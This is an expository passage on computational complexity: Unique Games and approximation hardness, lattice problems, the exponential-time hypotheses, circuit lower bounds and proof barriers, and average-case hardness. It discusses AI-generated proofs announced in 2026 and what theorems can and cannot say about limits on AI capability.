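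Prasad Raghavendra extended this pattern in 2008 to all constraint satisfaction problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints of given types as possible. If the UGC holds and P ≠ NP, an algorithm based on semidefinite programming achieves essentially the best ratio possible in polynomial time. However, as Heilman notes, the theorem doesn't give that ratio for a particular problem. An algorithm from 1997 achieves 0.836 for MAX-3-CUT, but only in August 2026 did Heilman prove that this is the best possible ratio if the UGC holds. To do so, he had to solve a geometric problem about dividing space into three equal sectors.

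These ratios apply to unrestricted networks. According to *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* (2026), fast algorithms can beat 0.878 on networks with a large independent set, but the barrier remains even for three-colourable networks.

### Evidence for the conjecture and a claimed proof

Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker statement in 2018, building on joint work with Irit Dinur and Kindler. They showed that it is NP-hard to tell a value near 1 from a value near 0 in 2-to-2 games, where each rule matches pairs of labels with pairs. For example, a rule might allow Monday or Tuesday for van A together with Wednesday or Thursday for van B.

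A 2-to-2 rule splits into two one-to-one rules. In the example, one rule allows Monday with Wednesday and Tuesday with Thursday, and the other allows Monday with Thursday and Tuesday with Wednesday. Any two days that satisfy the original rule satisfy exactly one of the new ones. Splitting every rule therefore turns a value near 1 into a value near 1/2, while a value near 0 stays near 0. This proves that distinguishing unique games of value near 1/2 from those of value near 0 is NP-hard. The UGC makes the same claim with a value near 1 in place of 1/2.

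The reduction to MAX-CUT fails if half the rules are broken, because a link from a broken rule is cut only about half the time. The best cut in the yes case would then fall from 84.5% of the links to about 67%, below the 74.2% achievable in the no case.

The main evidence against the conjecture was an algorithm by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer. It solves the gap problem for unique games of size N in about 2 to the power N^ξ steps, where ξ approaches 0 as the yes case approaches full satisfaction. If ξ is 0.1 and we ignore constants, a game with 10¹⁰ rules takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. The problem could still be NP-hard, but only if the reduction from 3-SAT produces very large games. If the reduction turned a formula of length L into a game of size L⁵, the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in about 2 to the power √L steps, far fewer than any known method needs, including those announced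 in October 2026. With ξ = 0.1, the game must therefore have a size of about L¹⁰ unless 3-SAT is much easier than it seems.

Before 2018, theorists had proved hardness only for unique games that this fast algorithm does not cover. Barak expected someone to refute the conjecture. He explains in Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* that the 2018 theorem changed his mind because it proved NP-hardness for games that the algorithm does cover.

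On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, including a claimed proof of the full conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a reduction from 3-SAT that produces games with value at least 1 − ε for satisfiable formulas and at most δ for unsatisfiable ones, where ε and δ can be chosen independently and as small as desired. The games' labels are bit strings, and each rule requires one of two labels to equal the other plus a fixed shift. The new gadget maps longer strings to labels so that a certain kind of random noise rarely changes the label, but sufficiently rich linear tests detect the noise at least one time in eight.

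The proof comes with 475 Lean files, which formalise the full statement and prove the PCP theorem from scratch. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), about half the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three, none of which had a Lean proof. The remaining risk for the UGC is that the Lean statement differs from the conjecture. This seems unlikely, because the conjecture is short and uses standard definitions, but specialists still have to confirm that the two match. Fei and colleagues, writing the same autumn, still treat the conjecture as open and call the 2018 result the best evidence for it.

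If the proof is correct, the last column of the table needs only P ≠ NP. Its limits still exclude only polynomial time.

### Results that no longer need the conjecture

Researchers have also proved some consequences of the UGC without assuming it. One concerns vertex cover when each link joins k points instead of two. With k = 4, for example, a hospital might want to train as few nurses as possible in a new procedure while having at least one trained nurse on every four-person shift. The simple method for ordinary links also works here. The hospital repeatedly picks a shift with no trained nurse and trains all four people on it, which takes at most four times as many nurses as necessary.

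*Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (Karthik C.S. and Minzer, 2026) shows that this simple method is essentially the best possible. For every k of at least 4 and every ε > 0, achieving a factor of k − ε is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm achieves a factor of 3.99 for the hospital's problem. The previous limit proved without assuming the UGC was 3 for four-person shifts.

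The proof starts from 2-to-2 games and encodes the labels as weighted groups of nurses. In the yes case, nurses with a fraction p of the total weight can go untrained, because no shift consists entirely of them. In the no case, nearly everyone needs training, so the proof rules out approximation within a factor of about 1/(1 − p). The older construction took one member of each k-person shift from one group and the other k − 1 from another, which limited p to 1 − 1/(k − 1). The new one takes at least two from each group and can raise p almost to 1 − 1/k. For k = 4, this increases the factor from 3 to 4. A three-person shift cannot be divided this way, and the factor for k = 3 is 1 + √2.

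ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found these proofs in interactive sessions with Karthik C.S. and Minzer, and later derived the results again in a single attempt. The two researchers wrote the manuscript themselves and are listed on it as communicators. Minzer also helped prove the 2-to-2 theorem, so at least one person who has read the argument knows its foundations very well.

Proving that colouring is hard needs a theorem whose yes case can satisfy every constraint, because a 3-colourable network can be coloured without violating any. The 2-to-2 theorem and the UGC don't meet this condition, since their yes cases may violate a few constraints. The theorem on 4-to-1 games by Fei and colleagues does, and they use it to prove that colouring a 3-colourable network with k colours is NP-hard for any fixed k. Previously this was known only for up to five colours. The result settles Khot's original question for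 every fixed number of colours, though the best algorithms still need about n^0.2 colours for a network of n points, or about 16 for a million points. Fei and colleagues worked out the proof themselves and used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading.

The same theorem has a consequence for matrix completion, the task of filling in a table so that a few underlying factors explain its entries. Companies use it to predict how customers would rate products. Suppose at least 90% of the entries are known, and three factors can explain them exactly. For any fixed k above 3, it is NP-hard to find k factors that explain them exactly while keeping the entries within a fixed bound. A related result covers solutions with errors, but only if the average squared error per entry shrinks as the table grows, which is more accuracy than predicted ratings usually need.

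### The closest vector problem

A lattice is the set of points we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the crossings of a slanted grid. The closest vector problem asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers often relies on such problems being hard.

Earlier theorems, which MathWorld lists, ruled out approximation factors that grow almost as fast as a power of n, the number of vectors. Speakers on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever point out that nobody had improved on this for more than 20 years. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that achieving a factor of n^(1/400) is NP-hard. This factor is a true power of n, but it doubles only when n grows by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε} and Binary Nearest Codeword*,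 then raised the exponent from 1/400 to any value below 1/2.

NP-hardness probably can't be proved for much larger factors. At a factor of about √n, both yes and no answers to the gap problem have short evidence that can be checked quickly. If the problem were still NP-hard there, every problem in NP would have such evidence for its no answers, which most theorists doubt. The best factor that fast algorithms guarantee is far larger than √n. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) gives it as 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/log n, which is almost exponential. Nobody has a fast algorithm for the factors in between, and NP-hardness is unlikely to be the reason. Lattice-based encryption relies on problems in this range, so its security needs a separate assumption.

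The original proof appears in the collection that accompanied OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI writes that its model generated the mathematical arguments, and that its staff helped prepare and formalise the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproven steps. Henry Yuen, a theorist who had worked for years on another of the ten problems, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the Lean proof for that problem gave him no understanding of the result.

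Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓ_p Norm with p > 2*, adapt the lattice proof's encoding to the problem of finding a lattice's shortest nonzero vector. This is some evidence that the encoding is sound, since adapting it would probably have exposed a serious error. But the main results of their paper also came from an OpenAI model, working from a general strategy the two researchers suggested, so the reuse is less independent than it looks.

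### What the exponential-time hypotheses add

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) rules out more superpolynomial running times when the reduction produces a smaller problem. If the reduction turns a formula with n variables into a network with N = n² points, ETH rules out only running times well below 2 to the power √N. If the network has little more than n points, ETH rules out nearly all running times below 2 to the power N.

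Karthik C.S. and Minzer give such a compact reduction for vertex cover with k points per link, but it proves hardness only up to a factor of k − 1 − ε. Under ETH, guaranteeing a factor of 2.99 for the four-person shifts would therefore take nearly exponential time, while for 3.99 they rule out only polynomial time.

Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis than ETH, states that for some δ > 0, it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − δ of the clauses. Because the hypothesis already includes a gap, a reduction from this problem doesn't need a PCP construction to create one, and so avoids the larger formula that the construction would produce. But Gap-ETH implies ETH, so it is false if OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms are correct. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*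 (2026) shows how Anthropic's method can also count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, which solves the gap problem directly in subexponential time.

According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation would give subexponential algorithms for some other problems, including vertex cover and independent set. The paper finds no such consequence for several problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness as a formula needs about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the speedup.

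The saving is very small. Anthropic's exponent for 3-SAT is at most a constant times n log log n/√log n. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the bound is still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the older ones on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Many lower bounds may therefore survive under a weaker assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is older than ETH and states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they don't reduce the exponent by a fixed power of L.

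For example, the lower bound of about K^(log K) for planning with informative observations would only weaken. If 3-SAT takes more than 2^(L^0.9) steps, the same reduction shows that planning takes more than K^((log K)^0.8) steps, which is still more than polynomial.

Some authors have begun to revise their papers. The references in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) list both a 2017 paper by Pasin Manurangsi with "ETH-hardness" in its title and an October 2026 version that has "Almost-ETH-hardness" instead.

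### Unachieved and unachievable ratios

Anyone who claims that AI cannot exceed some ratio should say whether a theorem rules it out or whether nobody has achieved it yet. Suppose the best cut of a network has 10,000 links. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm finds at least 8,785 on average. Guaranteeing 95% of the best cut on every network, or 9,500 links here, is NP-hard. Guaranteeing 90%, or 9,000 links, has been shown to be NP-hard only on the assumption that the UGC holds, which at present depends on OpenAI's proof. Neither a theorem nor the UGC supports the claim that no AI can guarantee the van a tour within 10% of the shortest.

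A program may beat an excluded ratio on a particular network, and even prove that it has, because the score from semidefinite programming is an upper limit on the best cut. If the score is 9,100 and a program finds a cut with 9,000 links, that cut is provably within about 1.1% of the best one.

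## What has been proved without assumptions

Work in 2026 challenged the 3SUM conjecture as well as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given integers add up to zero. Theorists had long conjectured that this takes about n² steps, and they used the conjecture to derive lower bounds for many other problems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams have solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps, for integers of polynomial size. This refutes the conjecture, although with a million integers it saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

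An unconditional lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption that could turn out to be false. Theorists have proved some very strong unconditional bounds, but not for the NP problems that arguments about AI usually cite.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that algorithms can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem that some algorithm solves in about n³ steps but no algorithm solves in n² steps.

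The proof constructs a program D that disagrees with every faster program on at least one input. Programs are texts, so one program can take another as its input. Given the text of a program p, padded with blanks to length n, D simulates p on this same padded text. D stops when p has answered or when D itself has run for n³ steps. It answers no if p has answered yes, and yes otherwise.

Suppose some program q solved the same problem as D in n² steps. D needs about n² log n steps to simulate q, including overhead. This is less than n³ once n is large, and we can make n as large as we like by adding blanks to the input. D therefore finishes the simulation in time and outputs the opposite of q's answer, so q is wrong on this input.

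With an exponential time limit, the same argument gives a problem in EXPTIME that no polynomial-time algorithm solves. Nobody needs to solve D's problem in practice, which matters when people cite the theorem as a limit on language models. But reductions from it prove that other problems, including chess on an n × n board, also have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The argument doesn't show that P and NP differ. D's answers have to differ from those of programs that take n², n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ steps, so no fixed polynomial limit on D's own running time is enough. Its problem would be in NP if yes answers had short evidence, but the obvious evidence is a record of the simulation, whose length grows faster than any polynomial. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the last three classes must contain problems that the class before it doesn't,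 but the theorem doesn't determine which.

### Counting gates

Many attempts to prove P ≠ NP use circuits instead of programs. A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate applies a fixed rule, such as AND or exclusive-or, to two values, which can be inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a separate circuit for every length. We can convert any program that runs for T steps into circuits with at most a constant times T log T gates. A proof that SAT needs more than polynomially many gates would therefore show that P ≠ NP.

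Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that nearly all functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. A yes-or-no function of 100 bits has a table of 2¹⁰⁰ answers, so there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ such functions. The lecture notes *Lecture 3*, on hard functions, compare this number with the number of circuits that have at most 2¹⁰⁰/10,000 gates, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶. Such a circuit can be described by listing each gate's rule and its two inputs, which takes fewer than 180 bits per gate, so there are fewer than 2 to the power 0.02 × 2¹⁰⁰ such circuits. Each circuit computes only one function, so together they compute only a tiny fraction of the functions.

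This argument doesn't identify a specific hard function. For explicit functions, the usual method is gate elimination, which fixes the inputs one at a time. If one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 whatever the other input is, so we can delete the gate and simplify the gates it feeds. If we can always delete at least three gates per input, the original circuit had at least about 3n gates, where n is the number of inputs.

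Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n in 1984. The first improvement, to (3 + 1/86)n, came more than thirty years later, and Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang reached 3.1n in 2022. In April 2026, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman still described 3.1n as the state of the art in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cited a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 3.5n, and by November Mishra and Santhanam had reached 4n. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), gate elimination as used in such proofs cannot give 5n.

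Nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound on circuit size for any function in NP. As of 2022, the best bound was 3.1n even for the much larger class E^NP, according to *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022). Algorithms for problems in E^NP may take exponential time and use an oracle that answers SAT questions. Refuting ETH would improve the 3.1n bound, because Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved that if ETH is false, some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits.

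### 3-SAT with 1,023 variables

The best bound for 3-SAT itself is lower than 4n. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) considers formulas with as many clauses as variables. A formula with 1,023 of each has 3,069 places in its clauses. Each place takes ten bits to name a variable and one bit to record whether it is negated, so the whole formula takes 33,759 bits.

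A proof checked in Lean shows that a circuit for 3-SAT needs at least about 17/7, or 2.43, times as many gates as input bits once the formulas are large enough. At 1,023 variables, the theorem gives a bound of only 33,758 gates, one fewer than the number of input bits. Any circuit needs that many to connect every input to the output. The theorem first improves on this minimum at 8,191 variables, by about 4%.

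No known theorem therefore rules out a circuit with 100,000 gates, about three times the number of input bits, that correctly decides every formula of this kind. Theorists don't expect such a circuit to exist. The formulas have up to 2¹⁰²³ assignments, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, and no known method avoids exponential search in the worst case for formulas near this size.

The proof of the 17/7 bound counts the gates needed to check which variables appear in each clause, and doesn't rely on this search being difficult. It uses formulas in which some clauses force certain variables to be false and the other clauses contain no negation. If such a formula is satisfiable, setting every unforced variable to true satisfies it.

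Stronger bounds hold for programs with very little memory. In 2007 Ryan Williams proved that no program solves SAT in n^1.8 steps if its memory grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, even n^0.01. His proof assumes that such a program exists and uses it to speed up other computations until one becomes faster than a hierarchy theorem allows. Williams and Samuel Buss later proved that arguments of this type cannot raise the exponent above about 1.802. The bound doesn't apply to a program with enough memory to store the formula.

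### Restricted circuits and Williams's method

Theorists have proved exponential lower bounds on the size of circuits that lack certain gates or have few layers. For example, a circuit made only of AND and OR gates needs exponentially many of them to detect large cliques. Such bounds can result from the restriction on the circuit rather than the difficulty of the problem. Circuits with only AND and OR gates also need more than polynomially many gates to decide whether a company can give each driver a different van that he or she is licensed to drive, yet an ordinary program can decide this in polynomial time.

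Williams's best-known result, from 2010, concerns ACC⁰ circuits. These have a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT, they have gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed number. Williams proved that ACC⁰ circuits of polynomial size cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have evidence that we can check in exponential time. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) explains the proof from the point of view of someone trying to discover it. The method gets a lower bound from a faster algorithm, as *the ryan wiliams combine* (2012) describes it.

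1. Find an algorithm that decides whether an ACC⁰ circuit can ever output 1, and does so slightly faster than by trying all 2ⁿ inputs.
2. Assume that small ACC⁰ circuits solve every problem in NEXP. It follows that the exponentially long evidence for a yes answer can be compressed into a small circuit that computes any requested bit of it.
3. Guess this circuit and use the algorithm from step 1 to check the evidence. This solves every problem in NEXP faster than the hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic time allows, so the assumption is false.

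Murray and Williams, in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Nondeterministic Quasi-Polytime*, extended the method from NEXP to problems whose evidence we can check in quasi-polynomial time, a class much closer to NP. The method still needs a fast satisfiability algorithm for the circuits in question, and no sufficiently fast one is known for general circuits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) shows that if we could certify somewhat faster than by exhaustive search that a large circuit never outputs 1, some problem solvable in nondeterministic time 2^O(n) would need circuits of nearly maximum size.

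### Bounds from OpenAI's models

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 include lower bounds for the permanent. To compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, we choose one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up these products over all possible choices. OpenAI reports that an arithmetic formula for the permanent must have size at least of order n⁴/log n. Such a formula uses only operations like addition and multiplication, and it must recompute an intermediate result each time that result is used. For n = 100, n⁴/log n is about 15 million, while the best known methods take around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps.

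According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI claimed in November that every arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. This lower bound holds for every n, so it gives a definite number for matrices of any size. For n = 10,000, it is 500 million operations, compared with 10¹² multiplications for the school method. The November claims by Anthropic and OpenAI about polynomials such as the sum over all tours go further, because they rule out circuits of every polynomial size.

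All these bounds apply to arithmetic circuits, which compute a polynomial using only arithmetic operations. An ordinary program can also read the digits of its numbers and make its next step depend on them, so the bounds don't carry over to programs.

OpenAI has also published a lower bound for Boolean circuits with three layers, an OR of ANDs of ORs. For about forty years, the best lower bounds for explicit functions had the form 2^(c√n), for a constant c. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that OpenAI's paper gives a function whose exponent grows faster than √n. Leslie Valiant had proved that an exponent growing faster than n/log log n would give the first superlinear lower bound for general circuits with about log n layers. For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000 and n/log log n is about 230,000, so a bound can improve on the earlier ones and still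 be far too weak for Valiant's theorem to apply.

The August proofs come with Lean certificates, but there is little independent confirmation so far. Yuen said the circuit bounds were among the results that felt most important to him, but he had read only the manuscript on his own problem. For matrix multiplication, the Lean proof covers only circuits without division, and iXBT found no announcement of an expert review. The three-layer bound has somewhat better support, because *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* builds on it and extends the work to every fixed number of layers from three up.

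### Three barriers to proving P ≠ NP

Theorists have also proved that several of their main techniques cannot separate P from NP.

The first such result, relativisation, concerns diagonalisation, the technique behind the time hierarchy theorem. The program D in that theorem's proof runs other programs without examining how they work. The proof therefore still holds if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step, because D can pass the simulated program's questions to the oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

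The oracle that makes P and NP equal solves a PSPACE-complete problem, which is so much help that short evidence adds nothing. The oracle that makes them different may hide one of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, and it only answers whether a given string is the hidden one. The hidden string is short evidence that something is hidden, but a program without it has to search. For n = 100, a million questions cover only about one in 10²⁴ of the strings. No proof of P ≠ NP can remain valid with every oracle, because it would also have to hold for the oracle that makes P and NP equal.

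Proofs about restricted circuits avoid this barrier because they examine individual gates. But Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that many of them have a common structure, which they called a natural proof. The proof uses a property of functions that satisfies three conditions:

- no function with small circuits has the property
- a fair share of all functions have it
- a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table, which has 1,048,576 entries for a function of 20 bits.

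Such a property would break pseudorandom functions, a common cryptographic tool. Cryptographers believe that small circuits with a secret key can compute these functions, and that no feasible test can distinguish their tables from random ones. The property would provide such a test, because random tables often have it and tables from small circuits never do. So if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates. The October algorithms for 3-SAT don't undermine this barrier, because it only requires that breaking the functions takes 2 to the power n^ε steps for some ε > 0, and those algorithms are much slower than that.

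*The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives an unconditional version of the barrier. It also shows that several classic bounds for three-layer circuits are natural in a strong sense, because even constant-depth circuits can test the property they use. It leaves open whether one other classic bound has such a proof. In *The Pattern Basis Approach to Circuit Complexity*, Smith (2016) proposes to avoid the barrier with a measure of hardness that fails the third condition because computing it takes as long as searching through all possible circuits.

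Algebrisation, the most recent barrier, concerns arithmetisation, which replaces logical formulas with polynomials. For example, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This polynomial gives the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers. At x = 2 and y = 3, it equals −1. Evaluating such polynomials at random points can expose an error in a long computation, so arithmetisation can prove results that diagonalisation alone cannot. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) mentions a 1998 theorem that a randomised relative of NEXP has no general circuits of polynomial size. The theorem provably fails with some oracles.

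An ordinary oracle answers only inputs made of zeros and ones. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson therefore introduced oracles extended by a low-degree polynomial, which agrees with the original oracle on those inputs and also gives answers for other numbers, such as 2 and 3. Known proofs by arithmetisation remain valid when one of the two complexity classes being compared gets the extended oracle and the other gets the original. But Aaronson and Wigderson showed that P = NP holds with some of these oracles and fails with others. The known ways of combining diagonalisation with arithmetisation therefore cannot settle whether P = NP.

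Williams's ACC⁰ theorem is important partly because its proof avoids these barriers. The proof's satisfiability algorithm uses the wiring of the circuit, which an oracle doesn't reveal. The final contradiction comes from diagonalisation and doesn't require a property that many functions share. The forum post *Recent results on lower bounds in circuit complexity* describes this as a possible way past relativisation and natural proofs, but says the result is still very far from P ≠ NP.

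### A bound of 10¹²⁵ gates

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1974 that a fixed, finite problem is beyond any physical computer. The problem is to decide whether sentences are true in a logic whose variables stand for whole numbers or finite sets of whole numbers. Sentences can express that one number comes right after another or belongs to a set, and they can use "for every" and "there is". One true sentence is "for every finite set, there is a number outside it". Any circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols has at least 10¹²⁵ gates, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

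Their proof turns Shannon's argument into a bound for an explicit problem. Counting shows that some functions of a few hundred bits need enormous circuits. A short sentence can single one of them out, for example as the first function in alphabetical order that no circuit with a given number of gates computes. The sentence can be short because a variable for a finite set can encode the function's table or an entire circuit. For every input x, we can write a sentence that is true exactly when the function's value at x is 1. A circuit that decides all these sentences can compute the function with little extra circuitry, so it must also be enormous.

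This method doesn't reach NP because its descriptions refer to objects that are too large. The table of a function on 400 bits has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ entries, while the evidence for an NP problem can be only polynomially long. The description must also express that every small circuit fails, and there is no obvious way to use NP evidence to establish a claim about all circuits.

Ravi Kannan used a similar idea in 1982 to find functions of nearly maximum circuit size in Σ₃E, a class that allows exponential time and three alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". Researchers have since proved that smaller classes also contain such functions. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* proves this for a class that still allows exponential time, along with immediate answers to questions about randomised proof checking.

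### What a concrete limit would have to specify

The theorem of Stockmeyer and Meyer specifies a task, an input size and a number of gates. They later extended it to circuits that use random bits and may err with a small probability on each input. A limit on an AI system's capability would need to specify the same things, with an error tolerance that suits the real task.

For the delivery company, such a theorem might state that no circuit with fewer than 10²⁰ gates can find a trip within 5% of the shortest for at least 90% of 1,000-address lists drawn from a stated distribution.

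A theorem of this kind would also apply to a trained neural network, because a network with fixed weights and a fixed input length is a circuit. Suppose a system performs 10¹⁵ additions and multiplications to answer a question, and each takes about 1,000 gates. Ruling out that system would require a proof that the task needs more than 10¹⁸ gates. For 3-SAT with 1,023 variables and 1,023 clauses, the proven lower bound is 33,758 gates.

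## Whether the instances that occur are hard

A claim that no program can plan good trips for 90% of 1,000-address lists has no definite meaning until someone specifies where the lists come from. A program may plan good trips for nearly all lists of a city's customers and still fail on every list that a mathematician constructs to defeat it. A problem can lack a fast worst-case algorithm and still be quickly solvable on most instances, as Impagliazzo points out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), so NP-hardness alone doesn't prove such a claim.

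### Levin's definition

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s. It deals with distributional problems, each of which pairs a problem with a probability distribution over its instances.

Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of points in a network to decide whether to link them, then ask whether three colours are enough to give linked points different colours. This question is NP-complete for networks in general. But a random network of 100 points contains on average about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to each other, and any such group needs four colours. A program can look for one of these groups and answer no when it finds one. Networks without such a group are so rare that the program can try every colouring on them and still be fast on average.

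Under Levin's definition, an algorithm with running time t is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the average of t^ε over inputs of size n is at most proportional to n. The definition uses t^ε instead of t because whether the average of t is polynomial can depend on the type of computer. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on most inputs and 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ, so that its average is about n² + 1. On a machine that squares every running time, the rare input takes 4ⁿ steps and the average exceeds 2ⁿ. With ε = 1/4, the algorithm meets Levin's condition on both machines.

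A distributional problem is hard on average if there is some δ > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, is right with probability above 1 − δ at all large input sizes. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) gives a definition of this kind. The claim must specify the distribution, because for any problem with hard instances we can choose a distribution that produces only those. Levin avoided this by considering only distributions whose probabilities a fast program can compute.

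He also found a counterpart to NP-completeness. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, describes how he proved one distributional problem complete, which means that if it is easy on average, so is every NP problem with a distribution of this kind. Impagliazzo and Levin extended the theory to every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Theorists know thousands of natural NP-complete problems but very few natural problems that are complete in Levin's sense.

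### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows whether any NP problem is hard on average. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, exactly one of which is ours.

| World | What is true there | What it means for everyday problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something as good in practice | Programs find the best routes quickly, and encryption with short keys fails |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but no fast process produces them often | Route planners almost always succeed, and encryption with short keys fails |
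| Pessiland | Fast processes produce hard instances, but not together with their solutions | Some everyday problems may be hard, and encryption with short keys still fails |
| Minicrypt | Fast processes produce hard instances with known solutions, but public-key encryption is impossible | People who already share a key can communicate in secret |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Strangers can agree on a secret key over an open line |

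Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher who wants to set the young Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve. In Heuristica, the teacher would have to search a long time for such a problem. In Pessiland, he can easily set one but can't show the class the solution. In Minicrypt, he can set one and show the solution. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, calls Pessiland the worst of the five because it has hard problems without the benefit of cryptography. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, sums up Algorithmica as a paradise where AI rules and nobody has secrets.

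Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania. If they are right, hard distributions exist for some problems, but the delivery company's own address lists could still be easy.

### From worst case to average case

For some problems, worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness. Computing the permanent, the sum of products in OpenAI's lower bound for arithmetic formulas, is one of them. Suppose a program is right for 99% of 10 × 10 tables, with all arithmetic done modulo 13. To find the permanent of a particular table A, we draw a random table R and run the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + 11R. Each of these tables on its own is uniformly random, so all eleven answers are right with probability at least 89%. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most 10, so eleven correct values determine it, and setting t = 0 gives the permanent of A. A program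 that is right for most tables can therefore be used to find the permanent of any table.

The permanent is not an NP problem, since computing it amounts to counting solutions. Nobody has found a similar method for an NP-complete problem. A theorem that Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2003 implies that the usual kind of reduction, in which no question depends on an earlier answer, probably can't provide one.

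In the simplest case, a reduction turns a formula into 10,000 random questions, about 40% of which have a yes answer. Someone trying to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable could give evidence for roughly 4,000 yes answers and mark the rest as no. They can't fake a yes, because each one needs evidence. They also can't hide many yes answers, because the total would be too low. They could hide a few, but the reduction has to tolerate occasional errors anyway. Unsatisfiable formulas would therefore have short evidence of their unsatisfiability, given a little extra information (such as the 40%) for each formula length. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP by allowing more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". Most theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

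Shuichi Hirahara found a way around this obstacle in 2021. He proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*). The obstacle applies to reductions that work with any average-case solver, however it gets its answers, but Hirahara's argument works only if the solver is a fast program.

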